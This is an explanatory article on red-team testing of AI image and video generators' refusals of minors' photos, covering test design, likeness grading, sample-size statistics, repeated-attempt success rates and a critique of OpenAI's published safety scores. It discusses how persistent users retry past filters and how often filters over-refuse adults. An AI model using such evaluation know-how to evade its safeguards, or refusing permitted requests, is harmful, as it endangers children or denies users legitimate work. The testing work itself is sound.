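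The requests can be few and ordinary, such as a ski slope, a watercolour and a birthday card, plus a short video if the service makes them. None should mention an age. The testers send them in random order through the same product that customers use, because a filter that works on its own in a laboratory may not work there. They also record the date and version. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, recommends realistic tests within legal limits and suggests using several languages, which matters here if a prompt check works better in English than in Turkish.

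### Grading the decision and the likeness

A service can accept a photo of a real girl but depict an invented one instead, which protects her if the invented girl doesn't look like her. It can also refuse the photo and then offer a picture "inspired by" it that her friends would recognise as her at once. Testers therefore have to grade both whether the service refused and how closely any output resembles the child.

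| Service's answer to a minor's photo | Output resembles the person | Output doesn't resemble the person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the request | Miss | Failed or deliberate substitution |
| Offers an invented person instead | Miss | Correct, if the user knows about the change |
| Refuses and shows nothing | Cannot occur | Correct |

The volunteers are good judges of their own childhood faces, but they know which photo they supplied and may see a likeness that others wouldn't. To correct for this, the testers run a blind test in which they show a grader the output beside six photos of similar children, including the volunteer's, and ask which child it depicts. Graders would be right about one time in six by guessing, so if they are right much more often, the service has kept the likeness. A face matcher can screen large numbers of outputs first, but a person should check the cartoons and anything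 near the cut-off.

The testers grade the same two things for adults. An accepted request that produces a stranger's face isn't a false refusal, but a filter may have silently removed the likeness because it misclassified the adult as a minor.

### How many people are enough

A filter that misses no minors in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. Testers usually look for the highest rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no misses. With 300 trials, they solve (1 − m)^300 = 0.05 and get m = 0.99%, so a filter that passed all 300 could still miss about one minor in a hundred. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this rate.

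| Independent trials | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A small team can recruit 300 volunteers, which is enough to rule out a bad filter. Showing that a filter misses fewer than one minor in a thousand takes 3,000 volunteers, and few providers could recruit that many.

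A useful estimate of the miss rate requires fewer people for older teenagers, because their miss rate is higher. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points requires about 385 people. Measuring it that precisely for girls and boys separately, in each of six skin-tone groups, requires about 4,600. A provider that can't test that many people should report the wider margin of error for each group instead of merging groups to make the margin look small.

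### Why ten photos of one child are not ten trials

The calculations above assume that each trial is independent. Photos of the same person aren't, because if the software estimates a girl's age as 22 in one picture, it will probably do the same in the next. Testers with 30 volunteers and ten photos of each have 300 photos, but if the filter always gives the same answer for the same person, they learn no more than they would from one photo of each. A test with no misses would then be consistent with a miss rate as high as 9.5%.

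Results for different photos of the same person usually agree in part. The number ρ measures this agreement, from 0 for none beyond chance to 1 for complete agreement. With k photos per person, the number of independent photos the test is equivalent to is roughly the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 photos are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and a test with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 5%. Extra photos of the same volunteers are useful for studying lighting or pose, but adding volunteers improves the estimate of the miss rate much more.

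### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants a picture of a classmate can try again after a refusal, so a filter that rarely misses a single request can still be weak against a persistent pupil. In OpenAI's 2024 test, its Sora classifier missed 2.1% of requests. At that rate, if each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.979^10, or about 19%.

The 19% is too high if repeated tries tend to give the same result, as they may with the same photo and software. In the extreme case, the filter always accepts photos of the same 2.1% of teenagers and always refuses the rest. Ten tries then succeed no more often than one, but the filter does not protect those 2.1%.

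Testers can send ten requests for each of 500 minors to find out whether the refusal fails repeatedly for a few people or occasionally for many. If 100 of the 5,000 requests succeed, they might all involve the same 10 minors, or they might involve about 90 whose photos mostly got through once. The provider should therefore publish the share of minors for whom any request succeeded as well as the share of requests that succeeded. The provider needs a better age estimator if the same 10 minors always get through, but if the failures are spread across 90, it may be enough for the service to remember which photos it has already refused, which requires storing a fingerprint of each one for a while.

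### Reporting the ages around 18

Filters miss older teenagers far more often than young children, so an average over all minors can hide a high miss rate for the older group, as in these invented results.

| Age in the photo | People | Wrong decisions | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 600 | 3 misses | 0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |
| 15 to 17 | 400 | 60 misses | 15% | 12–19% |
| 18 to 24 | 400 | 220 false refusals | 55% | 50–60% |
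| 25 and over | 600 | 24 false refusals | 4% | 3–6% |

The miss rate is 6.3% over all minors, and the false refusal rate is 24.4% over all adults. Neither average describes the rate at any particular age very well. A provider could lower the miss rate to about 3% without changing the software, by adding 1,000 young children to the test. Requiring separate figures for ages 15 to 17 and 18 to 24 prevents this. If there are enough volunteers, a separate figure for each year of age from 15 to 17 is better still.

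### What OpenAI's scores cover

OpenAI publishes more than most image companies, so its results are a fair guide to current practice. For Sora 2, it collected thousands of prompts from testers who had tried to break the rules. It ran them through a version of the model without its usual refusals, to test the filters on the worst material. It then measured how often the filters blocked unsafe videos and how often they let harmless ones through.

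| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Adult nudity, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The best feature of this table is that it pairs two scores for each filter. The self-harm filter scored highest at blocking harmful videos but lowest at allowing harmless ones, of which it stopped about one in 19. Anyone who saw only the blocking scores would think it the best of the six. But OpenAI didn't say how many videos were in each category, so readers can't work out the margins of error. It also gave no scores for minors, although its outside testers had looked at youth safety and the use of people's likenesses.

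The results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 are less useful for judging a refusal. OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, and counted how often an unsafe picture would have reached the user.

| Test area | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
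| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |

The 1.09% is a share of deliberately difficult prompts, so it doesn't mean that one in a hundred ChatGPT pictures is unsafe. Some categories also seem to contain few prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, of which one got past Sunburst's safeguards, two past Flare's and four past those of Images 2.0. A single failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%. The extremism figures are consistent with just 39 prompts, and even zero failures in 39 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. OpenAI warns that the sample sizes limit the precision of its results and that its automated labels may contain errors.

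The law is a good reason to leave sexual images of children out of such tests, but it doesn't prevent a company from adding a category for minors. For example, the company could ask its own product to turn consenting volunteers' school photos into pictures of them on a ski slope. These scores also don't measure false refusals, and neither do the Images 2.0 results. A parent can't learn from either table whether ChatGPT would animate or redraw a stranger's photo of her son.

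### What a useful disclosure would contain

A provider should begin by stating the exact rule and the expected decisions, because the rule determines whether accepting 5% of children's photos is a failure or an oddly strict result. It should also give the product version and test dates, and explain where the photos came from and how the testers established people's ages.

The results should give the number of different people as well as the number of photos, and report misses and false refusals for each age group, each with a margin of error. They should break down the same figures by sex and skin tone, and separately for single portraits, group photos and video. They should also report how often an accepted request produced a recognisable likeness, and what happened when testers tried ten times.

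The provider should keep private which photos got through and which changes to a picture most often fooled the filter, because this would help people get past it. It can give the details to an auditor and publish the failure rates. It should still say which groups the filter protects badly, because that information is more useful to parents of 17-year-old girls, for example, than to an abuser, who can find it out by trying.

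Companies have an incentive to delay publication until their results look good. A 15% miss rate for older teenagers would bring bad press, which a rival that had tested nothing would avoid. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every large provider to publish the same table.

### Testing after release

After release, appeals are the easiest evidence to collect. OpenAI told Sora 2 users when it had acted against them and gave them a chance to respond. If 200 adults successfully appeal in a month, the filter wrongly refused at least 200. The real number could be 20,000, because most people won't appeal a refusal over something as minor as a birthday card. Appeals are almost no help in finding requests the filter should have refused but didn't, since users who got what they asked for have no reason to complain. To find those, the provider depends on reports from the people depicted,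 and it should accept reports from children and parents who have no account.

A provider could also have staff check a random sample of accepted photos. If 0.5% of accepted photos show minors, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. Staff would have to look through hundreds of strangers' private pictures to find them, and might still miss the 17-year-olds. Sending the volunteers' photos through the live service every week is more informative and doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

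Testers should rerun the full test after any change to the model, the filters, the threshold or the instructions that a language model uses to judge requests. OpenAI's 2025 results for its under-18 classifier don't show how well Images 2.5 performs, because Images 2.5 uses different checks. To compare two versions, testers run the same photos through both and look at the ones where the results differ. Suppose an old filter missed 20 of 500 minors and a new one misses 12. If the new filter caught nine of the old one's misses and made one new one, the evidence of improvement is fairly strong, since two equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare Images 2.5 with Images 2.0. If the new filter had instead caught 18 of the old one's misses and made 10 new ones, the totals would be the same but the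 evidence of improvement would be weak.

Developers who see the same test photos every month will start to tune the filter to them, perhaps without meaning to. A separate team should keep some of the photos hidden from the developers and replace part of the set each year, which also lets volunteers withdraw.

American law may come to require some of this. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would make chatbot providers assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot or a materially different version of it, and once a year. Providers would also have to publish the risks they found and submit to independent audits. The bill's definition of a chatbot looks broad enough to cover ChatGPT, including its image tool, but it excludes systems that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, so an app that only edits photos might not be covered.

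Outside auditors should run their own tests rather than only review the company's results. They should choose the photos, keep them secret from the developers and be free to publish whatever they find. They also need accounts that the provider won't close when they send hundreds of requests that its filters refuse. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Outsiders could study Grok's public posts, but if a service shows its pictures only to the person who requested them, the provider has to give auditors access.
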